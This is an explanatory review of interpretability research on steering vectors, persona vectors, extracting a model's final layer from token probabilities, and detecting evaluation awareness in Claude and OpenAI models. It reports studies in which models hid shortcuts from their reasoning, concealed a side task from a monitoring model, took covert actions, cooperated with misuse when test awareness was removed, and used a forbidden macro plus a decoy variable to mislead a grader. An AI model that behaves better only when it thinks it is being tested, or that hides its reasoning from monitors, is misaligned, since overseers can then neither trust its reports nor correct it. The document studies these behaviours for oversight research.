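The projection difference took 142 seconds per 1,000 examples. A simpler version that leaves out the model's own reply took 57 seconds, and a more elaborate method, which uses gradients to estimate each example's effect on the weights, took 1,170 seconds. The two faster methods worked well when the flawed data resembled the trait, as harmful medical advice resembles evil. The simplest method sometimes failed completely on arithmetic mistakes. A wrong sum does not resemble evil, so its activations may score low even though training on many wrong sums makes the model worse.

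Filtering gave modest gains on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2 7B on a public collection of human-written conversations, which raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the simplest filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8.

A high projection doesn't reveal what kind of problem the data contain. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight persona vectors to compare two ways of training a model on the same false facts. Only sycophancy separated the two sets of text for all seven facts, and the paper calls it the hardest of the traits to interpret as a clean sign of misalignment. *Don't Blame the Preferences* (2026) projects the data from each stage of training onto a sycophancy vector to learn where the trait comes from. It treats a high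 projection as suggestive, which is a reason to retrain without the suspect data and see whether the trait goes away.

Without activations, a developer can have a language model read the examples, which works for open flattery. Lambert notes that the projection difference also catches examples that language-model filters miss. The developer can instead fine-tune a test model on the data and have a judge score its replies. This measures the actual effect and would catch the arithmetic mistakes that the simplest filter overlooked. But each run produces one score for a whole batch, so ranking thousands of examples this way would take too many runs to be practical. OpenAI's mixtures with 5% bad data also show that a batch can pass while containing the start of a problem.

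People who own the training data can also compute the projections on an open model and train the closed one on the data that passes. Nobody has established how well one model's ranking of the data predicts the data's effect on another model. The natural check is a trial fine-tune of the closed model, which OpenAI's customers will soon be unable to run.

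## What outputs can and cannot reveal about the inside of a model

An API customer can measure how often a model refuses requests or flatters users, but cannot identify the refusal direction or persona vector inside the model from text alone, because many internal directions could produce the same text. Token probabilities reveal more, though mainly about the model's last layer. An investigator without token probabilities can study an open model instead and hope that the closed one is similar.

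### Different vectors, same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that even the effects of steering don't determine the steering vector. Suppose a researcher adds αv to an activation at a middle layer. If α is small, the logits change by approximately

αJv,

where J is a matrix of sensitivities. Each row of J belongs to one token of the vocabulary and lists how much that token's logit changes per unit of increase in each entry of the activation. Now suppose some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so steering with v + v₀ changes the logits exactly as steering with v does. Any multiple of v₀ would work too, so infinitely many vectors share one effect. The set of all such v₀ is called the null space of J.

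For a small example, take activations with three entries, a vocabulary of two tokens, and

J = [[1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0]].

The third entry of the activation affects neither logit. Steering with v = (1, 0, 0) or v′ = (1, 0, 5) therefore changes the logits by the same amount, (1, 0), even though the cosine similarity of the two vectors is 1/√26, or about 0.2. Someone who saw only the logits could not tell which vector the researcher had added.

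The two vectors are interchangeable for some purposes, but they can rank conversations in opposite orders. For example, two conversations with activations (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) score 1 and 0 along v, but about 0.2 and 0.98 along v′ scaled to length one. A persona vector that steers well may therefore be a poor monitor, so researchers need to test it separately for steering and monitoring.

An investigator with only an API is worse off, because they cannot add the steering vector v to the model's activations at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath also describe an ambiguity that involves no approximation. In a simple layered network, one can multiply every activation at a layer by an invertible matrix A and change the next layer's weights to undo it. This changes the steering vector from v to Av but leaves the outputs identical for every input, so no number of queries could distinguish the two versions.

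### How well the experiments support the argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their argument on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B with five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness). For each trait they computed a steering vector v, the difference in means from 50 pairs of prompts. They then steered with v alone, or with v plus a random vector perpendicular to it, and had classifiers score the replies to 100 test prompts. They measured the gap between the two sets of scores with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the gap averaged 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen.

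These gaps may be small more because the added vectors were short than because of the null space. Each random vector had length one, while v kept its natural length. If v has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length one turns it by less than six degrees, so we would not expect the replies to change much.

An appendix to the paper makes a fairer comparison by adding perpendicular vectors as long as v and measuring how far the logits move. These vectors moved the logits 85% to 105% as far as v did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama. A vector in the null space would not have moved the logits at all, so an observer with access to the logits could easily have told the two interventions apart.

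Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that these shifts were smaller than the gap between steering with v and steering with an unrelated random vector. The ratio of the shift to that gap was 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen. But two perpendicular vectors of equal length are √2 times that length apart, so the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, if every direction affected the logits equally. Llama's ratios were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, mostly because v moved its logits further than a random vector did. This makes v unusual, but the effects of the other directions can still be detected in the logits.

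The classifiers were also coarse. For politeness, truthfulness and agreeableness, the team used a general-purpose language classifier not trained on those traits. The team also steered with a second vector, the direction in which the activations varied most, and compared the results with those from v. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, so they pointed partly in opposite directions, yet the scores differed by a Cohen's d of only 0.19. The simplest explanation is that neither vector changed the measured sentiment much. Venkatesh and Kurapath state that their vectors reliably shifted behaviour, but their tables of trait scores compare steered replies only with other steered replies, so the tables don't show how large that shift was.

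In another test, which used several kinds of prompts, the gap between v and the altered vector reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this to noisy classifiers, but noise would shrink the gap, because it increases the standard deviation in the denominator of Cohen's d.

The paper's estimate of the null space is even weaker. It reports that 94% of the activation space is invisible in Llama and 86% in Qwen, although its own formula gives about 99% and 93%. The estimate is based on how activations vary across 200 prompts and does not use J. Two hundred activations can vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096-dimensional space would show no variation, regardless of how the model used it.

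J may have no exact null space. It has a row for every token in the vocabulary, which is far more rows than columns, so nothing guarantees that any v₀ gives exactly zero. J also differs from prompt to prompt, and a hidden v₀ would have to give zero for every prompt. The formula αJv holds only for small α. In the simplified model used by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, logits change in proportion to α, and they needed a separate result for strong steering in real transformers.

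If the logits respond only weakly to some directions, an observer with limited or noisy measurements cannot recover the part of a vector that lies along them. The problem is worst for someone who sees only sampled text.

### What steering proves to someone with the weights

The argument also limits what white-box researchers can conclude. If a model starts to flatter when a researcher adds v, this shows that v is enough to cause flattery, but not that the model's ordinary flattery involves all of v, or any of it. The same problem arises in practice with the cones of refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found, and with the nearly perpendicular role vectors that Kelkar and colleagues used to reduce sycophancy.

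A successful steering experiment does not answer this question, but researchers with access to the internals can. In the three-entry example, they could check whether the third entry rises when the model flatters without steering. They could also compute J and remove the part of v′ that has no effect on the logits.

Steering a model may also fail to show what ordinary users could make it do. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, under fairly general assumptions, a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt produces. Intuitively, prompts are made of tokens, so they can be listed one by one, and each produces a single activation at a given layer and position. The reachable activations are therefore separate points in a continuous space, and adding a steering vector will almost surely miss them all. The proof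 covers difference-in-means vectors as well as random ones. Mishra and colleagues conclude that a successful steering attack does not establish that a model is vulnerable to prompts.

Their warning is sensible, but the proof gives it little support, because it rules out only exact matches. It would also rule out an activation that differed from a natural one by a billionth. The null-space argument weakens any stronger reading, because if different activations can produce nearly the same output, a prompt might produce the steered behaviour without reproducing the steered activation. A prompt can certainly produce sycophancy, since the sycophancy vector comes from replies that the model wrote when told to flatter.

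Mishra and colleagues ran more informative experiments on three open models. They tried to reconstruct a prompt from the steered activations, and separately tried putting many examples before the original prompt. Neither method produced activations close to the steered ones, and the reconstructed prompts did not produce the steered replies. This is evidence that steered states can be hard to reach by prompting, though other search methods might do better.

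### Recovering the last layer from token probabilities

An investigator who gets token probabilities can learn some definite facts about a model's internals, such as its width, which is the number of entries in its residual stream. The last step of a transformer multiplies the final activation h by a fixed matrix W to produce the logits, Wh. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and h has 4,000 entries, the 100,000 logits contain only 4,000 independent numbers. Once the investigator has collected the logits for 4,000 sufficiently varied prompts, the logits for any further prompt will be a weighted sum of those already collected. The investigator can therefore find the width by counting how many such prompts it takes to reach this point.

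Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, applied this principle to models behind OpenAI's API, with the company's permission. They found widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, and recovered the whole final matrix of both for under $20. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish.

The recovered matrix is WG, where G is an unknown invertible matrix, rather than W itself, because (WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh and the logits are the same either way. The same calculation gives the investigator every final activation in the form G⁻¹h. This is a substantial gain, because a linear probe can read a property from G⁻¹h as well as from h, and the investigator could compute a difference in means in the altered coordinates.

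However, this method does not recover angles. For example, if G⁻¹ = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.71. The method therefore could not have established that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 are nearly perpendicular, even if both had been in the last layer. Carlini and colleagues show that G can in principle be narrowed to a transformation that preserves angles, but they have no efficient way to do this.

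Complete knowledge of a model's outputs would settle some questions about how its last layer is organized. In many language models, for example, the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the one from "lucky" to "luckiest". *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under suitable conditions, this kind of parallelism holds either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them.

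Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that two models can have nearly identical output probabilities while their final activations are far from being linear transformations of each other. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the difference in log-probability over outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Unlikely tokens contribute little to this average, so two models can agree on the likely tokens, differ greatly on the rest, and still have a tiny divergence. Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance that compares log-probabilities across all tokens, and prove that models close by that measure do have similar representations.

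Sampling text has the same weakness as the KL divergence. A thousand replies give a good estimate of how often common tokens appear, but almost no information about the relative logits of tokens that never appear in them. Nielsen and colleagues also found the problem outside constructed examples. They trained image classifiers that performed about equally well, yet some pairs had quite different representations.

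All of these results concern the last layer. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to reach earlier layers, because the computation before the last step is nonlinear. Researchers usually take refusal and persona vectors from the middle layers. Arditi and colleagues avoided the last layers because a refusal direction computed from logits might affect only the opening word of a refusal.

### How much information survives in the logits

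The final activation may carry information that the reply doesn't mention. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this information reaches the logits. They showed computer-generated scenes of simple objects to three open models that accept images, and asked for one-word answers to questions such as whether the image contained a blue sphere. They then trained linear probes to predict other facts about the scene, either from activations or from the logits for that word. The table gives their results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

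| What the probe could read | Colour of the object | Material | Size | Average error in the number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 50% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Logits of "Yes" and "No" | 14% | 50% | 56% | 1.78 |
| Top 20 logits for each answer | 48% | 61% | 67% | 1.55 |
| Logits of some 70 to 80 tokens | 85% | 71% | 81% | 1.27 |
| Activations at the best layer | 85% | 84% | 89% | 0.60 |

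The logits of 70 to 80 tokens predicted the object's colour as well as the activations did, and its size almost as well, but they contained much less information about the rest of the scene. The question often named the colour, so some of this is unsurprising, but Fedzechkina and colleagues could also predict features of the object that the question had not mentioned. An outsider would need labelled examples to train a probe on the logits. About 100 queries were enough to beat chance, and adding more helped little beyond about 5,000.

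This result shows that token probabilities can reveal facts the model registered but left out of its answer. It doesn't show that those facts influenced the answer, and changing the logits after the model has computed them can't test whether they did.

Longer outputs also have a measurable structure. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built large tables of a model's next-token logits, with a row for each opening text and columns for possible continuations. In trained models, a few underlying patterns accounted for most of such a table, so the row for one opening was close to a weighted sum of the rows for others. The same weights still worked fairly well when the researchers replaced the continuations with scrambled text, and different models shared many of these relationships. An untrained model lacked the structure,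 which appeared early in training.

Golowich and colleagues proved that a model whose tables have exactly this structure is equivalent to a much simpler one, which keeps a short list of numbers as its state and multiplies it by a fixed matrix for each new token. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) builds on this equivalence to study when one can learn a model from its logits. The simple model may predict a transformer's outputs well, but the transformer doesn't compute them that way. The simple model's state is a good summary of what the transformer will write, but there is no reason to expect it to contain the transformer's refusal direction.

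Providers have blocked much of this research. After Carlini and colleagues reported their attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. OpenAI had already stopped giving customers probabilities for the tokens of their own prompts in 2023. Its newest models, like Anthropic's, return no token probabilities.

These restrictions protect the companies' models, but they also take away a way for auditors to identify a model. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) shows that customers can use the structure of the last layer as a signature to recognize a model and detect some kinds of update. This would have helped auditors prove which version of a model produced a reply, a problem raised earlier. The paper argues that the benefits of such checks outweigh the harm to providers, and recommends no change to their APIs.

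### Studying an open model instead

Investigators who cannot see inside a closed model often study an open one. This makes sense if different models represent refusal or sycophancy in similar ways, and there is some evidence that they do.

Directions from two models cannot be compared entry by entry, because the models' activations may have different numbers of entries and no entry has a fixed meaning. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, solved this by running the same 300 reference prompts through every model. They subtracted each model's average activation over the prompts from its activation on each prompt, then took the cosine similarity between each direction and each of the 300 results. Every direction then becomes a list of 300 numbers. If the refusal directions of two models both point towards the activations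 for prompts 12 and 80 and away from those for prompt 45, their lists will be similar.

Kim and Han compared ten directions, including refusal, sycophancy and toxicity, in five models. The lists for the same trait had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 among Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral 7B and Phi-4, but 0.19 between Gemma 2 and those four. Some of Gemma's directions pointed the opposite way.

The agreement among the four is real but probably somewhat inflated. For each model, Kim and Han chose the layer where the directions agreed best. Some directions also contrast very different kinds of text. The toxicity direction, for instance, separates toxic online comments from news articles, so two models' toxicity directions could match because both models distinguish comments from news.

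Transferring a direction to another model is a stronger test. Kim and Han averaged the refusal lists of the other four models and used Mistral's activations on the 300 prompts to turn the average back into a vector for Mistral. They used no examples of refusal from Mistral. Raising the steering strength from −5 to +5 increased Mistral's refusal rate by 22 percentage points on prompts like those used to define the direction, and by 43 and 46 points on two other test sets. A random vector had almost no effect.

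Other studies found similar transfers between more closely related models. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) trained a mapping between layers of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. A refusal vector mapped from either model to the other worked about as well as the receiving model's own. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that steering vectors transfer if the matrices that turn activations into logits have a similar orientation in both models.

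None of these methods works on a closed model. The mapping between the Gemma models requires activations from both, and the third method requires the final matrix of each. Kim and Han's method requires the least, but an API customer cannot get the target's activations on 300 harmless prompts that it uses. If a company supplied them, outsiders could estimate a refusal direction for its model, but they would still depend on the company to steer the model with it or to provide activations for new prompts.

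The more basic difficulty is that a direction alone does not measure how strongly a closed model represents a request as harmful. An investigator also needs the closed model's own activation for that request, because an open model's activation shows only what the open model represents. Scores also do not mean the same thing in every model, as the refusal measurements in Llama and Qwen showed. Even the sign of a vector's effect can differ, as it did for the Scientist role in Gemma and Qwen.

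An outsider also cannot tell from a closed model's behaviour whether it resembles the four that agree or is an exception like Gemma 2. Gemma 2 declines harmful requests much as the others do, and the difference was visible only in its activations.

Open models are more useful as a source of predictions about closed ones. Attacks designed using gradients from open models, for example, have also worked on closed models. If a certain style of persuasion weakens the refusal signal in several open models, an investigator can try that style on a closed model and count refusals. A lower refusal rate would confirm the prediction about behaviour. It would also make it more plausible that the closed model has the same mechanism, but it wouldn't prove it, because the wording might instead have got past a filter or changed the model's judgement of harm.

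Predictions of this kind are most reliable for behaviour that many models learn from similar training, such as refusing to help build a bomb, and least reliable for behaviour peculiar to one model. For example, if a developer has accidentally rewarded a model for misleading its testers, or someone has planted a secret loyalty in it, an open model without that training has no corresponding direction.

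## Detecting test awareness that a model does not mention

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can distort a behavioural test whatever the test measures, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than it would with real users. If the model doesn't mention the test, its transcript looks just like one from a model that behaves well everywhere.

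Suppose a model helps with harmful requests 10% of the time when it believes they are real and 2% of the time when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 60% of an investigator's scenarios as tests, the investigator will measure a rate of 5.2%. If the model mentions only one in six of the tests it recognizes, discarding the transcripts in which it does so raises the measured rate to just 5.6%. The measured rate could also be too high, since a model that takes a scenario for fiction might play the villain.

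### Written reasoning

A model's written reasoning is the easiest evidence to read, and it sometimes includes a remark that the scenario looks like a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark among the models whose developers have reported such remarks. API customers rarely see these remarks because they get at most a summary of the reasoning.

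A model's remark about being tested does not show that test awareness changes its behaviour. Apollo Research and OpenAI examined this by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and measuring how often it took covert actions, meaning steps that it hid from the people it was working for. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning.

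The starting rates differ, presumably because the team removed remarks about testing from reasoning that contained them and added such remarks to reasoning that did not. If so, removal closed almost the whole gap between the two groups, and insertion closed about half of it. This is good evidence that what o3 wrote about testing changed what it did next. The results may understate the effect of recognizing the test, because the scenario that prompted a deleted remark remains, and o3 may still recognize it as a test.

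The experiment required no activations, but it did require control over the reasoning text, which customers of the newest closed models don't have.

Written reasoning is useful only as long as models write down what influences them, and training can change whether they do. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of scoring well without doing the task as intended. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4%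 at the end.

If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The penalty would then have reduced the number that the model mentioned only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run did not concern test awareness, but a developer who penalized remarks about being tested would similarly risk reducing the remarks without reducing how often the model recognizes a test.

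Reasoning can also become less revealing without such a penalty. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to complete a harmful side task without alerting a second model that monitors it. Claude Opus 4.5 referred to the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, compared with 26% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had tried not to reward or penalize the reasoning directly during training, but an error caused this to happen in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes.

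### Probes for test-like prompts

Investigators with white-box access can look for test awareness in the activations instead. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built probes for Llama 3.3 70B. For their preferred probe, they gave the model questions such as whether it was aware of being evaluated, once with the answer "Yes" filled in and once with "No". The probe is the difference between the mean activations at the two answers. To classify a new prompt, they scored each token's activation along that direction, averaged the scores and compared the average with a threshold.

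They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt from real use. Random guessing gives 0.5, and the probe reached 0.816 at layer 23. Classifying by prompt length gave 0.584, and a probe made from "Yes" and "No" answers, with no question about testing, gave 0.682. The team built 480 probes and chose the best layers by their scores on the same benchmark, so 0.816 is probably slightly too high.

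The team then applied the probe to four published sets of prompts for studying deception. The probe classified as test-like 100% of the prompts about insider trading, 94% of those about deliberate underperformance, 81% of those about role-playing and 37% of those in the fourth set, which were shorter and closer to real situations. If the probe is right, the model represents most of these prompts as tests rather than real use. However, test-like prompts tended to have more structure and formatting, and the probe also classified users' ordinary mathematics questions as test-like when they resembled benchmark problems. The probe may therefore be detecting how a prompt looks, which the model can represent without also representing that it is being tested.

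### Steering against test awareness

Steering can show whether such a direction affects behaviour. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published with the model, describes an experiment with four vectors. Three came from pairs of prompts in which one indicated a test and the other did not, and the fourth came from a pair that described a scenario as fictional or real. Anthropic subtracted each vector at every layer while another model tested Opus 4.6 in long simulated conversations. The steering strength was 0.1, where 1 is the average length of an activation in the middle layer. Stronger steering began to produce garbled or odd replies.

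The only vector with a marked effect was the difference between a sentence about an AI undergoing testing in a simulated conversation and a sentence about an AI having a conversation. Subtracting it made Opus 4.6 mention testing less often and misbehave moderately more, mainly by cooperating with harmful system prompts and with users who wanted to misuse it. Control vectors made from pairs such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it had much smaller effects.

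Most other results were negative. Under every vector, Opus 4.6 almost never blackmailed anyone, framed anyone for a crime, sabotaged research, flattered users or helped to deceive them. Its scores on two sets of biology questions did not rise either, so there was no sign that it had been hiding knowledge.

Anthropic checked the blackmail test with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. By this measure, steering almost eliminated remarks about testing but left a fairly high rate of awareness that Opus 4.6 did not mention. The result is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because the model may have declined to blackmail anyone partly because it still recognized the test.

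Anthropic ran a similar experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, using vectors for recognizing a test, sensitivity to monitoring and behaving differently when observed. Subtracting any of these vectors reduced the model's remarks about testing and moderately increased misbehaviour. Cooperation with misuse again rose most. Deception rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 without steering.

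The rise in cooperation with misuse has two possible explanations. The models may behave worse with real users than in tests, as the o3 experiment suggests. Or, as Anthropic proposes for Opus 4.6, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, even in real conversations. Steering would then have removed a safeguard that is also present with real users, and the unsteered test would be more accurate. The experiments do not show which explanation is correct. Apollo Research advises evaluators to assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects any black-box result. That is a prudent assumption when designing tests, but it goes beyond these findings as a factual claim, because most kinds of misbehaviour hardly changed.

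### How a natural language autoencoder works

To use a probe or a steering vector, researchers must decide in advance what to look for. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary words without needing a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports training such autoencoders for three Claude models.

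The autoencoder consists of two language models, both derived from the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, is a full copy. Its prompt asks for a description of an activation and contains a placeholder token. The researchers replace the list of numbers that normally represents this token with the activation h, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens. The second model, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one h came from. It reads z, and a final learned step turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of h, written AR(z).

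Training minimizes the average squared distance between the original and the estimate,

E||h − AR(z)||²,

with all activations first scaled to length one. To make the result easier to interpret, the team converts it into the fraction of variance explained,

1 − E||h − AR(z)||² / E||h − h̄||²,

where h̄ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄, and the estimates lie at 0.15 from the originals, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Always guessing h̄ would give 0, and perfect reconstruction would give 1.

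An untrained copy of a model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a token, so training has two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that break off partway and describes what a language model would be attending to at that point. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This stage usually brings the variance explained to 0.3 or 0.4.

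In the second stage, the two models train together on new activations without example descriptions. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Gradients do not pass through sampled words, so the team trains the verbalizer with reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, the reward for each is −||h − AR(z)||², and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A further penalty discourages departures from normal language. The trained autoencoders explained 60 to 80% of the variance.

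The loss does not require explanations to be readable or true. The two models could in principle develop a private code, and in some early runs without the first stage, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. The team tested the finished autoencoders for such a code by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

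### Checks on the explanations

The most convincing check came from a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned that language long before the model began to reply, and before any obvious clue in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that the training data included prompts translated into English whose replies were still in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data.

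The researchers also tested whether the content of an explanation affects behaviour. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt gave a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the explanations did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the results. Opus 4.6 gave odd numbers more often than it did without steering or with a random vector. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the vector was not simply promoting the words of the answer. However, the set-up was fragile, and the original behaviour did not seem to recur through the public API.

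In a training task that forbade macros, Mythos Preview used one anyway and added an unused variable named "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The model's text did not mention a grader, but the explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead one. Anthropic did not test whether thoughts of a grader caused the behaviour. A careful reader of the script could have reached much the same conclusion from the variable's suspicious name alone.

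### Unmentioned awareness in Claude models

Anthropic used a verbalizer to look for test awareness throughout its automated audits of Mythos Preview. It first discarded transcripts in which the scenario mentioned testing. For each of the model's turns, it took the activation at the colon after the label "Assistant", just before the reply. A grader then checked whether the verbalizer's explanation of that activation indicated a test, and a grader also checked the model's own text. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card, gives the full breakdown.

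| Where the turn showed awareness of a test | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| In the explanation only | 6.5% |
| In the model's text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

In one scenario, Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant for an illegal marketplace, and a user tried to buy highly enriched uranium. The model refused and treated the danger as real in its reasoning, but the explanations described a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

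For comparison, Anthropic ran the same check on about 2,700 turns from its staff's use of Claude Code, a programming tool. The explanations indicated that the model suspected a test in seven of those turns (0.3%), so false alarms seem too rare to account for the 6.5%. Anthropic warns that false alarms might be more common in real conversations with higher stakes, which would be a fairer comparison.

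The table also shows that the method misses many cases. Mythos Preview mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns, but the explanations clearly indicated test awareness in only about a quarter of those turns. One likely reason is that Anthropic read a single activation before each reply, and the model may recognize a test only while writing. The true rate of unmentioned awareness could therefore be well above 6.5%.

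Anthropic also built a difference-in-means probe. It was noisy, and its scores correlated only weakly with the verdicts from the explanations. Either at least one of the two methods measures test awareness poorly, or they measure different things.

It is also unclear how much the unmentioned awareness affected the model's behaviour. It was especially common in some scenarios, such as those that threatened the model with shutdown, but Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores on those scenarios and on others. The scenarios differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that awareness had no effect. Anthropic still reports significant rates of evaluation awareness in the later Claude Mythos 5, which does not always put that awareness into words.

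### Tests of the measurement

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three changes that should raise or lower this belief in Opus 4.6 and checked whether their measurement moved in the expected direction. For each transcript, they read the explanations at 50 random tokens and counted the transcript as showing test awareness if a grader found it in any of them. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

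The team first compared tests with real use. The method flagged two of 50 Claude Code transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. The team treated this 4% as a rough noise floor and looked for rates above 5%. Ten of 16 evaluations exceeded 5%, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems. The rate was below 1% in ordinary chats on claude.ai.

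A noise floor based on two transcripts out of 50 is unreliable, since the true rate for coding sessions could be as high as 14%. An evaluation with a rate of 6% or 8% may not differ from real use. The rates of 16% and 26% are more convincing because they exceed that upper limit.

Next, the team steered Opus 4.6 towards or away from test awareness on six evaluations. The measured rate rose and fell as predicted on all six, including two on which the model never mentioned a test. This shows that the verbalizer can detect the concept of testing when researchers have put it into the activations, but it is weaker evidence that the verbalizer can detect beliefs the model forms by itself.

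For the third change, the team had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests. For example, an exam question about identifying a chemical became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory. The measured rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise. This is the best evidence of the three, because the researchers changed only what the model read. But rewriting an exam question also removes the features of an exam, and a model can recognize an exam question without concluding that the person asking is testing it. The grader was supposed to ignore explanations that only described a task's format, but the researchers found this rule difficult to specify.

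In the blackmail test, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair. The explanations indicated test awareness in fewer transcripts than the model's own text did, although in some transcripts they revealed awareness that the text did not mention, such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that 50 tokens are a small sample of a reply several thousand tokens long, in which the remark about testing may take up one sentence. But they also found no sign of awareness in the explanations of tokens right next to such remarks, which sampling can't explain.

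In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic used an activation oracle on the same test, also sampling 50 tokens, and found very high rates of unmentioned awareness. The autoencoder and the oracle therefore gave different results for the same model with much the same sampling. The oracle may have overestimated awareness, since a question can suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording the question shifted their oracles' scores by about 10%. Alternatively, the autoencoder may have missed awareness that was present. Without a direct measure of belief, choosing between these explanations is a matter of judgement.

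### Invented details and uncalibrated rates

Explanations often include false statements about the text the model has read. One explanation of a passage on Korean history named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Further training did not reduce such errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the errors usually fit the subject, that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that statements are more likely to be true if they recur across several tokens. They advise reading explanations for their themes and confirming any finding by another method.

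Their measure of test awareness doesn't follow this advice, because a single mention among 50 tokens is enough to flag a transcript. If each token independently had a 0.1% chance of an invented reference to testing, about 5% of transcripts would contain at least one. A 0.6% chance per token would give 26%, the figure for SWE-bench Verified. Invention is unlikely to explain that whole figure, because the rate in ordinary chats is low, but the calculation shows how much the rate depends on the number of tokens sampled.

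Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the rates are uncalibrated and that the rule of one mention in 50 is arbitrary. A rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. They recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions, as Anthropic does with Petri scores.

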